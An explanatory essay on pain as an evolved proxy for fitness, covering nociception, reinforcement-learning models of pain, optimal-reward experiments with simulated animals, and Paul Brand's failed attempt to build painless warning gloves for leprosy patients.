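# Pain as a Stand-In for Fitness: How Faithful the Signal Is, and What Is Learned When It Misleads

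## What it means for pain to stand in for fitness

Pain is an unpleasant state that usually accompanies injury or the threat of it. People can describe it in words, while other animals show it by pulling away, guarding the injured part and later avoiding whatever hurt them. Biologists explain that pain evolved because it led animals to escape damage, rest while they healed and remember the cause, and animals that did so left more descendants. Neuroscientists now also describe pain in terms of learning theory, as a signal the brain uses to make harmful actions less likely in future.

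Both descriptions share the idea that pain is an internal representation of one state as less fit than another. Fitness is an organism's expected contribution to later generations through survival and reproduction. Selection favours fitness, but no organism has a sense organ for it, and an animal can act only on what its body can detect. Pain is one of the internal signals that an animal acts on instead, which makes it a proxy for fitness.

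Pain is internal in the sense that the nervous system produces it in response to something in the world, such as the heat of a stove. In *Pain*, the neuroscientist Ben Seymour describes a conditioning procedure that shows how much pain can vary even when the stimulus stays the same. If food reliably follows a painful stimulus, the trained subject stops showing any aversive response and treats the stimulus as a sign of food, while still distinguishing it from other stimuli.

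A representation can also be wrong, and van Hateren (2018), in *A theory of consciousness*, explains why with two equations. Fitness *f* results from a complicated physical process *F* acting on *w*, the part of the world that matters to the organism, including its own body (*f* = *Fw*). The organism's estimate of its fitness, *x*, results from a much simpler process *X* acting on *u*, the part of the world that its senses reach (*x* = *Xu*). Since *u* leaves out most of *w*, and *X* is far simpler than *F*, *x* can only approximate *f*. Selection keeps the estimate reasonably adequate, because organisms with poor estimates do worse. But the estimate has many components, including pain, and the accuracy of any one component matters only as far as it improves the total. By that reasoning, a pain system could exaggerate for a very long time without selection correcting it, as long as the animal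 as a whole did well. van Hateren also builds a speculative theory of consciousness on these equations, in which a low estimate increases random variation in the organism, but the argument about proxies doesn't depend on that theory.

Van Hateren treats fitness as a propensity, which one could quantify by combining expected lifetime with reproductive rate, and which changes from moment to moment with food and health. Because fitness is an expectation, a reckless leap does not make an animal fitter if it survives only by luck. "Less fit" is a comparison, so pain can usefully signal that standing on a thorn is worse for a starving animal than stepping off it, even though the animal's fitness may be low wherever it stands.

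Pain is linked to fitness through damage to the body. Seymour describes pain as a means of minimising harm, and less harm usually means more descendants. But this is not always so, because selection shapes organisms to maximise reproduction, not health or freedom from pain, as Nesse and Schulkin (2019) point out in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*. An animal that runs from a predator on a torn leg worsens the injury but improves its chances of surviving to reproduce. In severe danger, the body's own opioids, the endorphins, reduce sensitivity to pain, which Nesse and Schulkin interpret as an adaptation for moments when action is essential despite the damage.

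### Nociception, pain and unpleasantness

Nociception is the detection of damaging or potentially damaging stimuli by specialised nerve cells. *Nociception versus Pain*, an explanatory page from the University of California, San Francisco, describes how thin nerve fibres, the C and Aδ fibres, carry the signal to the dorsal horn of the spinal cord. Cells there relay it to motor neurons, which pull the limb away, and to other neurons that produce automatic responses such as a rise in blood pressure. The brain can strengthen or weaken the response, but most of this circuitry lies in the spinal cord, whereas pain requires a working brain.

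Nociception and pain can each occur without the other. When a surgeon cuts into a patient under general anaesthesia, the patient's heart rate and blood pressure may rise, which is nociception without pain. Some people feel pain after a stroke without any nociception. The review *Pain Perception and Modulation* adds that people make small shifts of posture without noticing, which protect the body before anything hurts, and that amputees feel pain in a missing limb. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) therefore attached a warning to its current definition that nobody can infer pain solely from activity in sensory neurons. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) recounts how the association arrived at that definition, which describes pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" of the kind that goes with actual or potential tissue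 damage, whether or not there is any damage.

That definition joins a sensory side (where it hurts, how strongly, whether it burns or stabs) to an emotional one, the unpleasantness. Drugs and brain injuries can reduce one while leaving the other largely intact. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* collects several cases, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of patients who received morphine after their pain had begun. They commonly reported that the pain was as intense as before but that they no longer minded it. People who had undergone lobotomy said much the same. Ploner and colleagues described the reverse in 1999, in a German stroke patient with damage to the brain region that registers touch and heat on one side of the body. When the researchers heated a spot on the affected arm, he grew agitated and reported a clearly unpleasant feeling, but he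 could not say exactly where in the arm it was and rejected words such as "burning". This is one patient, and the morphine evidence rests on what people said about an odd experience. Still, the two kinds of case differ in which side of pain was reduced, as one would expect if the two sides depend on partly separate mechanisms.

They also complicate the definition of pain. Under the note to the IASP's 1979 definition, a pricking sensation without unpleasantness is not pain, so the morphine patients were using the word wrongly. Under the 2020 notes, clinicians should respect a person's report. Only the unpleasantness matters for the question of fitness. The sensory side helps an animal identify which part of its body is in trouble and what caused it, but a location and an intensity do not by themselves make a state worse than its alternative.

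### Learning from a number

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a learner can improve by trial and error when nobody shows it the right answer. The learner finds itself in some *state* (a kitchen, next to a stove) and takes an *action* (touching it). It then receives a *reward*, a single number that it is built to increase over time; a negative reward is a punishment. For each action in each state it stores a *value*, *Q*, its current prediction of the reward to come. After each attempt it corrects the prediction:

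*Q* becomes *Q* + *a*(*r* − *Q*)

*r* is the reward received, and *r* − *Q* is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the learner expected. The learning rate *a*, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap that each update closes. Suppose a burn counts as −10, *a* is 0.5, and a child starts with *Q* = 0 for touching the stove. One burn lowers *Q* to 0 + 0.5(−10 − 0) = −5, and a second lowers it to −7.5.

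This works when the punishment follows immediately. Seymour asks what a learner should do when five actions lead up to a pain and only one of them was the mistake. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. Reinforcement learning deals with it by using the next prediction in place of the final outcome, so the error becomes *r* + *Q*(next) − *Q*(now). Reaching towards the stove does not itself hurt, but it leads to a situation that the child now values at −5, so the next reach lowers the value of reaching from 0 to 0 + 0.5(0 − 5 − 0) = −2.5. With repetition, the negative value spreads back to the earliest reliable warning.

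In this scheme, Seymour argues, pain is the internal reinforcement signal, the *r*, and nociception is part of the sensing that comes before it. He cites a good deal of evidence that brains learn about pain through prediction errors, starting with an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2004. He does not claim that one equation covers everything, since inborn defences, conditioned reactions, learned habits and deliberate planning all respond to pain and need not share exactly the same signal. He thinks that consciously felt pain must at least affect planning, because anyone who has felt it will avoid it when given the choice. The review *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* explains that models of this sort also simplify the learner's task. They usually assume that the learner knows which state it is in, whereas a real animal has to infer the condition of its own body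 from uncertain evidence.

The size of *r* has no meaning on its own. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes Brian Tomasik's argument that if a learner lives for a fixed number of steps, adding the same large constant to every reward makes all the punishments positive but leaves the best course of action unchanged. Only differences between rewards affect behaviour, which is enough for a signal that serves to rank one state below another. The minus sign in the stove example therefore does not explain why burns feel bad. Tomasik's argument depends on the fixed lifespan, because where an action can shorten the life, a constant added to each step makes survival worth more.

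### Two loops and one burn

The equation doesn't specify where *r* comes from. A child doesn't decide that a burn counts as −10. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* attributes *r* to a slow outer loop, in which whole organisms survive and reproduce or fail to, and the kinds of nervous system that did well become more common. This loop surrounds a fast inner one, in which each organism learns within its lifetime.

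The essay illustrates the value of the inner loop with a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions of decisions and at the end receives one bit of information, with no indication of which decision was to blame. Evolution works under roughly these conditions. Its feedback reflects fitness itself, but it comes late and lives are lost in getting it. Pain comes soon after a mistake and can do so thousands of times in a life, but it may be a poor guide to fitness.

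The outer loop can adjust pain only if pain varies and the variation is heritable. Nesse and Schulkin report that genetic differences account for about 40% of the variation in pain sensitivity, and that particular gene variants produce twofold to threefold differences. They also report that a person who is very sensitive to heat may be rather insensitive to pressure. Selection therefore has to adjust different kinds of pain separately, and one kind may track harm more closely than another.

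Engineers have built the same arrangement deliberately. In 2018 Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained a population of 30 artificial players in a capture-the-flag video game. During matches, each player learned from points for flags and attacks. Between matches, a second process replaced weaker players with copies of stronger ones, changing, among other things, how much each kind of point counted as reward. Points came often and were quick to learn from, but a player could collect many and still lose the match.

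In Seymour's example, a child touches a hot stove. Heat excites the nociceptors in the skin, and a spinal reflex pulls the hand back. Inborn defences of this kind begin within a few hundred milliseconds at most. Fitness plays a part here only through evolutionary history, because ancestors with slower or weaker reflexes left fewer descendants. The brain then combines the signal with what the child expected to feel and produces a pain of a certain strength. Nothing in this step measures the child's chances of growing up or having children.

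Conditioning then links the sight of the stove to the pain, so the child draws back before contact, and the value of touching falls from 0 to −5. For some time the burnt skin hurts at a lighter touch than usual, which protects it while it heals. The reflex limited this burn, but Seymour sees the main benefit in all the later occasions when the child leaves stoves alone. Fitness enters only through those later occasions, as a statistic over many children. If children with such a pain system more often live to become parents, the system spreads. The child never learns of this effect, so the stored value would still be −5 even if the burn had been harmless in the long run.

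### Three faults

The inner loop has no access to fitness, so it can go wrong in several places, and someone who sees only the resulting behaviour can easily mistake one fault for another. One example is a man who hurt his back a year ago and still refuses to bend.

The signal may be wrong. Bending still hurts although the tissue has healed, and he is learning correctly from a false signal. Or the fault may be in his learning. Bending stopped hurting months ago, but he drew too broad a lesson from the original injury, or he never bends and so never has the painless experience that would correct his prediction. Seymour divides the possible causes of chronic pain in a similar way. Some lie in perception, such as a fixed belief that the injury persists, and others in valuation and learning, such as an excessive learning rate for bad outcomes or fear that spreads to harmless movements.

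The remaining possibility is that signal and learning both work but the environment has changed. Vaccination is the clearest case. The needle pierces tissue, the pain accurately signals this, and a child who learns from it to avoid needles has learned correctly. Through most of evolutionary history, sharp objects that broke the skin did not protect anyone against disease. Biologists use the word "mismatch" for such a difference between the environment in which selection shaped a trait and the one in which it now operates.

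*Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry*, a paper on mental illness, sorts failures of decision making in a similar way. Some stem from how a person frames the task, some from the mental mechanisms that solve it, and some from the past data the environment has provided. The last class is broader than mismatch because it includes a person with an unusual history as well as a species in a new environment.

In a living body, errors in belief and errors in action are hard to separate. *Homeostasis after injury* (Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour, 2026) models an injured animal that must represent the state of its injury under uncertainty and choose or withhold actions accordingly. The animal's beliefs about the injury affect which actions it will risk, and its actions affect what it can learn about the injury, so an error in either may soon produce an error in the other. Pain without damage is also not always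 a fault. A system that is wrong on most occasions may still be the best one available if its errors do little harm and the errors it prevents would do much more.

Accounts of what pain is for differ on how much of the way it works they treat as design. One view is that pain is a proxy already set by evolution, so a stubbed toe hurts at once and its owner need not calculate how the injury might affect their number of descendants. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* presents pain as a check on planning that must be hard to dismiss, because a mind that could switch it off would reason its way into serious injury. Nesse and Schulkin compare pain to a smoke detector, which gives many false alarms because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed fire. Some philosophers hold that pain is an instruction rather than a report, for instance to keep weight off an ankle, and that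 it may therefore be unwise to obey but cannot be false.

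## Pain as a proxy that evolution worked out in advance

A child who felt no pain and cared only about spreading its genes would see no reason to avoid stubbing its toe unless it realised that a stubbed toe slightly lowered its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* to explain why evolution produced creatures that care about pain, food and company instead of fitness. The argument also works as biology, although their paper is mainly about trained AI systems that come to pursue goals of their own, and they call the comparison with evolution no more than "an evocative analogy".

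A child who valued only fitness would have to work out how every knock, meal and friendship affected its eventual descendants, all while getting on with life. That would take effort, and a mistake could leave the child worse off than a simple dislike of pain would. Evolution can save it this work, because animals are born disliking tissue damage and can spend their thinking on how to avoid it. Hubinger and colleagues call this pre-computation. The early deaths of many animals had the same result as a calculation, though nothing in evolution literally calculates.

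The toe example probably overstates how much reasoning pain spares us. A clever adult could work out in a few minutes that injured feet are bad for its prospects, then remember the conclusion instead of working it out again. Having the answer worked out in advance helps infants most, because they run into table legs years before they can reason about reproduction.

Their other argument is about the length of the description and doesn't depend on speed. DNA limits how much the instructions for building a brain can specify. A creature that wanted to spread its genes would need a concept of genes, but nothing early humans could see or touch would have let them infer that DNA existed or that their actions affected its spread. So they would have needed an inborn model of DNA and of the many things that influence reproduction. A dislike of pain takes far less to specify, because the senses already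 supply the input and the genome only has to attach a negative value to it.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue informally that a process that improves a system in small steps, each of which must be useful on its own, will tend to reach the proxy first. A creature that values avoiding pain and one that values fitness must both be able to predict which actions lead to injury. The creature that values fitness must also connect injury to reproduction, which is useless until it can predict injury.

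An inborn proxy needs a fairly stable causal link to its target. A rough proxy may still be worth having if it frees enough effort for better planning, but the link must hold across generations because the proxy's value is fixed before the animal is born. Torn flesh has been bad for animals in nearly every environment. A particular berry may be poisonous in one valley and harmless in the next, so an inborn dislike of that berry would be much less useful than an inborn dislike of stomach pain and the ability to learn which berries cause it.

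### A hazard that kills once in 200 contacts

Suppose one in every 200 scratches from a thorny plant causes a fatal infection, and the other 199 heal completely. An animal with no inborn fear of the plant comes across it 100 times in its life.

If death is the animal's only feedback, it cannot learn. Each contact that it survives brings a reward of 0, so the value it stores for touching the plant stays at 0. The fatal contact would be very informative, but the animal dies before it can use the information. The chance of surviving all 100 contacts is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so about 39% of animals die of the plant and the rest learn nothing about it. An animal could learn by watching others, but only slowly. Even a plant this dangerous has about a 5% chance of causing no deaths in 598 contacts, so an animal would have to watch several hundred contacts without a death before it could be reasonably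 confident that a plant was safer than this one.

Now suppose each contact hurts, with a reward of −10, and the learning rate is 0.5, as in the stove example. The first scratch lowers the value of touching the plant to −5. If that is enough to keep the animal away, its lifetime risk of dying from the plant is 0.5%. If it takes three scratches, which lower the value to −8.75, the risk is about 1.5%. Out of 1,000 animals of each kind, the plant kills about 394 of those that learn only from death and at most 15 of those that feel pain. Selection would strongly favour pain here, although no surviving animal ever had evidence that the plant was deadly. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), a paper on simulated learners whose rewards evolve, describes effective training signals as frequent and unambiguous, and death in this example is far too rare to be a useful signal.

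The strength of the pain matters too. If the animal can expect four more offspring, it loses an average of 4/200, or 0.02, offspring per contact. Reaching past the thorns for fruit is worthwhile if the fruit adds 0.05 offspring and a mistake if it adds 0.01. If the pain had the right strength relative to the pleasure of the fruit, the animal would make the better choice in both cases without estimating these quantities. But the same pain would stop an old animal that can expect only one more offspring from reaching for fruit that adds 0.01, even though it should, because it loses only 0.005 offspring per contact.

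An inborn fear of this plant would prevent even the first scratch but protect against only that plant. Pain also protects against embers, teeth and thorns that the animal's ancestors never met. Pain works in this example because the thorns scratch on every contact. If the plant killed just as often without activating any nociceptors, an animal capable of pain would do no better than one whose only learning signal was death.

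### Choosing the best reward

The value of −10 was arbitrary. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, give a formal account of what the best value would be. They start with a learner, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function *F* that scores the whole history of a life, *h*. The optimal reward is then

best *r* = arg maxᵣ E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *h* is the learner's life when it learns from *r*, and E is the average over environments and chance. The best reward is the one whose learners end up fittest on average. The definition does not require *r* to resemble *F*, and it did not resemble *F* in their experiments.

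In one of these, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst by 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because animals penalised too heavily for thirst stayed well watered but ate too little.

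In this experiment thirst resembles pain, because it is bad only for what it prevents later. An animal rewarded only for eating could learn the importance of water if it had unlimited time, because the learning method eventually finds the best behaviour. The penalty for thirst helped because the animal has only a limited lifetime in which to learn. Singh and colleagues also suspect that the simplest fitness-based reward did badly because it had no negative values. Negative rewards make this kind of learner explore, since the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't. The best reward therefore depends on how the learner works as well as on its environment.

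The winning reward function also gave 1.0 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, which taken literally makes thirst pleasant after a meal. The researchers set these cases aside because the animals were seldom fed. Selection similarly has little influence on how much a very rare injury hurts, so there is no reason to expect pain to be well calibrated for such injuries.

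Singh and colleagues distinguish what the reward captures from what the animal learns. Water was equally useful in every environment, so its value could be built into the reward, but its location varied, so each animal had to learn where it was. In a second experiment, animals had to open boxes to reach food, but the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of each animal's life. The best reward made opening boxes attractive even then, so the animals were ready when food appeared. Most of the benefit of a child's painful falls may likewise come years later.

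### Why fitness itself can be a poor reward

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute these results to the learner's limits. A limited agent may come closer to its designer's goal by pursuing a different one, whereas an agent with unlimited ability would pursue the designer's goal perfectly if given it. They treat evolution as the designer of animals.

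They tested this with a simulated bird on a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it could not see the worm until it was on the same square, and it did not remember which corridors it had already checked. The designer's goal was measured by the number of worms eaten. The alternative reward combined worms with a bonus for novelty, equal to 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action repeated immediately earned no bonus, while one it had not taken for ten steps earned 0.9.

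| What guided the bird | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for worms only | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best mix of worms and novelty | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| A better model that tracked which corridors it had checked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms did far worse than one that moved at random. The best mix of rewards gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and worms a weight of only 0.147. The limited bird with this mix still ate about a third fewer worms than the bird with the better model, so the reward made up for much of its limitation but not all of it.

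Another experiment by Sorg and colleagues is closer to pain, because the best reward was mostly a heavy penalty on places where the bird's predictions had recently failed. A dark room lay between the bird and its food, and predictions failed there because the bird could not tell the room's two squares apart. A bird rewarded only for food kept going in and out on the same side and ate 0.0138 worms per step. Birds with the best reward took the long way round and ate 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 of the best bird that avoided the room. Sorg and colleagues then used the same reward in a world where a large fan, instead of darkness, upset the bird's predictions. Birds with this reward ate 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0335 for the food-only reward and 0.0806 for a reward optimised for the fan. The penalty carried over because entering places it could not predict made the bird eat less in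 both worlds, which is the stable link that Hubinger and colleagues ask for.

When the bird could see the worm, the benefit of a special reward depended on how far ahead the bird could plan. No worm was more than eight steps away, so a bird that could plan eight steps did as well with the simple goal as with any other. A bird that could not plan at all gained nothing from a better reward because it never used one. The benefit was greatest for birds between these extremes. Foresight alone does not always make a special reward unnecessary, though. The bird in the table had unlimited foresight and still needed the novelty bonus, because it could not perceive what it needed to know. Human beings can plan decades ahead, but pain could remain useful to them however well they planned, because they can't perceive the effect of a scratch on their eventual number of descendants.

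*Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, describes the existing results of this kind as "weak mitigation", meaning that there are rewards under which a limited agent does better. How to find those rewards is a separate question. Singh and colleagues tried every candidate on their list in simulation. In nature, real animals die during the search, which is limited to the variations that happen to arise.

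### Letting the reward evolve

Several researchers have therefore used simulated evolution to do the searching. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that animals that learn need at least one inborn way of judging their behaviour, and give the painfulness of damage as an example. Such an animal must be able to judge whether a change in its behaviour was an improvement. If it learned that way of judging, it must have used another to do so, and the series has to end with one that was not learned.

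Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning was possible with natural selection as the only feedback. Each of their simulated creatures inherited two neural networks. One chose its actions, and the other evaluated how things were going and trained the first. No programmer decided what the creatures should regard as good or bad. Populations that could both evolve and learn survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that could do only one. Kevin Kelly reports in his popular book *Out of Control* that some individuals lived for 25,000 time steps. Ackley and Littman also ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out.

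However, the creatures had a considerable advantage over real animals. Batali and Grundy point out that the evaluating network received the creature's health and energy as inputs, and that these two quantities determined which creatures died and which reproduced. Evolution only had to produce a network that rated more of each as better. A nociceptor doesn't measure an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing so directly.

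Batali and Grundy set a harder problem, using worlds with 16 states, numbered in binary, and four actions. In one world, a state added to fitness if its number contained two 1s, reduced it if there were three or four, and had no effect otherwise. The agents started with no information about which features of the world mattered, or even which belonged to their own bodies. In some of the simulations, agents evolved evaluations accurate enough for learning to make them fitter, though learning did not help in every world. The evolved evaluations were also systematically distorted, often in ways that improved behaviour. Some distortions exploited regularities in the world, and others made important features easier to learn. The most accurate evaluation is therefore not always the most useful, even when selection acts directly on the evaluation, and an animal could be better off with pain that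 exaggerates some dangers than with pain proportional to them all.

The most detailed model of this type concerns a bricklayer's knee. Maass, Janzen and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Afferent Architectures*, evolved artificial damage sensors for a simulated knee over a working life from 20 to 90. (Afferent nerves are those that carry signals towards the brain.) There were 64 sensors, and each received the same measurements *x* of stress, strain and shear. A sensor first combined these into one number, *u* = *w*·*x*, using its own weights *w*. It then updated its activity *a*:

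*a*(*t*) = (1 − β) *a*(*t* − 1) + β σ(α(*u* − θ))

θ is the sensor's threshold, α determines how sharply it responds around that threshold, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. β sets how fast the activity changes. If β is 0.1 and the load is far above the threshold, activity starting at 0 rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then about 0.27, and it fades again once the load is removed. A brief knock therefore registers weakly and a sustained strain builds up. The overall warning signal *c* is a weighted average of all the sensors.

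In the inner loop, a reinforcement learner decided how hard to work. Its reward was

*r* = task reward − λ₁*c* − λ₂Δ*D* − λ₃*m*

where Δ*D* is new damage to the knee, *m* is a warning based on memories of similar episodes, and the λs are fixed weights. An outer loop changed the sensors over 20 generations. It scored each set only after a learner had trained with it, by task performance minus a multiple of total damage. Sensors thus survived if they helped the learner to end up with a good working life, which makes this a version of the optimal reward problem with sensors in place of a table of numbers.

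The term Δ*D* makes the model less like an animal. The simulated bricklayer was punished for actual damage as well as for the sensors' warning of it, whereas a real animal has no direct measure of damage to its joints. When Maass and colleagues removed the warning signal and left only direct feedback about damage, average task performance fell from 0.166 to −0.024. With hand-designed sensors instead of evolved ones, it was 0.012. This supports the idea that a learner can learn from a well-chosen proxy what it would learn too late from the harm itself. But the researchers did not report a test with the evolved warning and no penalty for actual damage, which is the situation of an animal in pain. The results therefore don't show how well the proxy would work alone.

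They also compared the evolved sensors with several alternatives. Task performance was −0.020 with the evolved sensors, −0.052 with rule-based ones, and −0.085 and −0.072 with two learning methods designed to limit risk without such sensors. The average warning signal was 0.18 with the evolved sensors and 0.49 with the hand-designed ones. The researchers count the lower signal as greater efficiency, but it is an improvement only if damage stays equally low.

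Some of the other figures do not agree with each other. Maass and colleagues report in one place that the evolved signal was 15.4 times more stable with age than the hand-designed one, and in another that it was 33.1 times more stable. They say that older workers reduced their work intensity by 23%, but the averages they give, 0.642 at age 20 and 0.528 at age 80, imply 18%. When they removed a component that compares the knee's movement with that of a healthy knee, total damage rose to 4.01 from −0.045 in the full system, although the model defines damage so that it can't be negative. The benefits of memory were also inconsistent, and the researchers had no human data for comparison. The model shows that evolution can in principle produce a useful pain-like signal through its effect on learning, but it is weak evidence about how large the benefit would be.

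### A rival view: an estimate of fitness itself

In all these models the learner responds to particular conditions, such as thirst or strain, and nothing inside it represents its overall fitness. Van Hateren proposes that organisms do have such a representation, the estimate *x* described earlier, and that pain is one of its components. He accepts that evolved and learned responses deal with familiar problems. The estimate is for unfamiliar problems, where the organism has no ready response and can only change at random. He argues that the organism can still change by the right amount. It should change little when it is doing well and a lot when it is likely to die, since staying as it is would then probably be fatal. To do this, it needs something inside it that tracks its overall fitness.

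The two views are closer than they seem. Van Hateren's estimate relies on what the senses can detect and does not require animals to understand genes, so the arguments about computation and description length count against a full model of reproduction more than against his proposal. The two views disagree about whether anything combines the components into a total that has effects of its own.

Animals' ability to weigh one need against another does not show that they estimate fitness. An animal that must choose between a thorn and an empty stomach needs some common scale for pain and hunger. But the simulated animals of Singh and colleagues used a single number for both hunger and thirst, and that number was a reward chosen for its effect on learning, not an estimate of fitness. van Hateren points to large areas of the brain that evaluate biological value, but he acknowledges that they may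 work mainly through evolved and learned mechanisms. He assumes that the estimate exists in order to see what would follow, without claiming to have demonstrated it.

Some facts about pain fit better with the view that it is a response to local causes than with the view that it is an estimate of fitness. A vasectomy greatly reduces the number of children a man can expect to have, yet it hurts about as much as other small operations. A broken finger usually hurts much more, though it affects his reproduction far less. The body also suppresses pain in severe danger. If pain were an estimate of fitness, an animal fleeing with a torn leg should feel intense pain, because its prospects are poor. If pain is instead a reward that evolution has shaped for its effects on behaviour, it makes sense for pain to fade when it would only slow the animal down.

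van Hateren could fall back on his point that only the total has to be accurate. He also defines fitness broadly enough to include help given to relatives and cultural influence, so the vasectomy lowers it by less than a count of children would suggest. These replies are consistent with his theory, but they make it difficult to test by looking at pain alone. A better test would use a new problem for which an animal has no evolved or learned response. On his account, a fall in the animal's overall prospects should make its behaviour more variable in general, whether the cause is injury, hunger or something else. If pain is only a local signal, an injury should mainly change behaviour connected with the injury.

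## Pain as a check that planning cannot switch off

People sometimes plan badly, deciding that a sprained ankle will bear a long walk or that a pan has cooled enough to lift. Gwern Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that mistakes like these are why pain has to hurt. If pain were a neutral message, people could weigh it against their plans and dismiss it like a pop-up window, even when the plan was wrong, because a wrong plan usually looks right to the person who made it. Because pain hurts, it continues to discourage the action whatever the plan predicted.

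Branwen calls the painfulness of pain a ground truth for the planner, using the engineering term for data against which predictions are checked. Someone who expects a walk to be comfortable can compare that expectation with how their ankle feels after a mile, and changing the plan on paper won't change how the ankle feels.

Evolution selects for survival and reproduction over many generations, and by that measure pain is only a rough proxy. A planner has no access to that record, so it has to treat pain as ground truth, just as the artificial players in the capture-the-flag experiment had to take their points as given during a match.

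"Ground truth" here means that the planner has to accept the signal, even if it is inaccurate. The man whose healed back hurts when he bends gets the same correction as a man with a torn muscle and changes his plans in the same way.

Branwen quotes a comparison by Gary Drescher that helps separate this role from the strength of an urge. People plan around avoiding pain, but they rarely plan their day around avoiding a sneeze, even though the urge to sneeze is very hard to suppress.

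### A mind that enjoys hot sand

A thirsty person who runs across hot desert sand to reach water suffers, even when running is the best thing to do. In 2005 the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella, whom Branwen also quotes, saw no reason in principle why a nervous system could not make the run feel good in such cases. A mind that worked this way would have no inner conflict. Morsella left it to evolutionary biology to explain why human minds work differently.

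Branwen replies that such a mind would have no protection against its own errors. The sand may be hotter or the oasis farther away than it expected, or there may be no oasis. If the mind enjoys running whenever it judges running to be wise, its burning feet do not count against that judgement, and it could happily run in circles until it was crippled.

Some invented numbers show how the error would grow. Suppose water is worth 20, each step on the sand hurts by 1, and a runner expects to find water after ten steps. The predicted value of the run is 20 − 10 = 10. But there is no water, and the runner takes 30 steps before getting off the sand. With the update rule and the learning rate of 0.5 from the stove example, the stored value of the run falls to 10 + 0.5(−30 − 10) = −10, so the runner will avoid that route in future. Suppose Morsella's mind starts with the same value but gets a pleasure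 of 1 for every step it considers wise. If it considers all 30 steps wise, it gets +30, and the stored value rises to 10 + 0.5(30 − 10) = 20, which makes the route more attractive even though the trip failed.

This is a little unfair to Morsella, because the mind he describes could also notice that no water had arrived and rate the plan lower. But that would teach it nothing about its feet. For that, it would need a measure of damage that counted against the plan regardless of what the plan had predicted, and such a measure would serve the same function as pain. Branwen wonders whether a mind of this kind would feel "meta-pain" when its plans failed.

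Pain also carries no information about whether the oasis exists. A runner who remains convinced that the water is ten steps further on will always calculate that ten more painful steps are worth it, since stopping would not undo the pain already suffered. Pain can stop this runner only by acting on something other than the calculation, such as habits or inborn reactions, which may turn the runner back even when reasoning favors going on.

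### Warnings that patients could ignore

The closest thing to an experiment on painless warnings took place at a leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana. Leprosy destroys nerves in the cooler parts of the body, and patients who cannot feel their hands and feet injure them repeatedly. In *The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), the surgeon Paul Brand describes trying to build these patients a substitute for pain. Engineers at Louisiana State University made pressure sensors smaller than a shirt button, and the team fitted them into gloves and socks. One engineer joked that healthy people would want the system too, because it would have the good parts of pain without the bad.

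The first version used a device like a hearing aid, which hummed at normal pressures, buzzed at slight danger and made a piercing noise at serious danger. A patient turning a screwdriver too hard would hear the noise, decide the glove was giving another false signal, and keep turning. Blinking lights worked no better.

The team then tried a small coil that gave a harmless but painful electric shock. They taped it into the armpit, where leprosy does not usually damage the nerves because the area is warm. Some volunteers dropped out. Those who stayed tended to resent the shocks as punishment for breaking rules and did not connect them with danger to their hands.

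Brand lost hope in the project while watching Charles, one of his most conscientious volunteers, work on a motorcycle engine. Charles put his weight on a wrench to loosen a rusted bolt, got a shock and jerked back. He thought for a moment, reached under his arm and disconnected a wire, then forced the bolt loose and reconnected the wire. The team abandoned the project after five years and more than a million dollars. Brand concluded that a warning has to be unpleasant and that the patient must have no way to turn it off. Branwen relies on this story and writes of "patients" disabling the shocks, but Brand describes only Charles doing so.

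Brand's project is weak evidence that a warning must be unpleasant, because its painless warnings were also unreliable. Short circuits set off false alarms, and the sensors, which cost about $450 each, corroded or wore out after a few hundred uses. Working sensors had a fixed threshold, whereas Brand estimated that an infected finger becomes ten times more sensitive to pain. The worst injuries came from ordinary pressures repeated thousands of times, as in walking, and the team found no practical way to program a sensor for them. Patients who ignored the equipment may have correctly learned that its signals were unreliable. A fair test would have compared a painful alarm with a painless one of the same accuracy.

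Charles's case better supports the other half of Brand's conclusion. The shock was unpleasant enough to stop him, but he preferred disconnecting the wire to enduring more shocks or leaving the bolt where it was. If people can turn off a signal without dealing with its cause, making the signal more unpleasant gives them a stronger reason to turn it off. Still, Brand does not report that Charles hurt his hand, and people with healthy nerves force rusted bolts too, so his decision may have been sensible.

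Another patient, Pedro, managed much better without any equipment. He had lost all feeling in his left hand except in one spot on the palm, about the size of a nickel. He used that spot to test a cup of coffee before picking it up, and he kept the hand free of damage for fifteen years. His signal was accurate, came from the hand itself and had no wire to disconnect, so we can't tell from his case which of these advantages protected him. His case does suggest that the gloves failed for several reasons.

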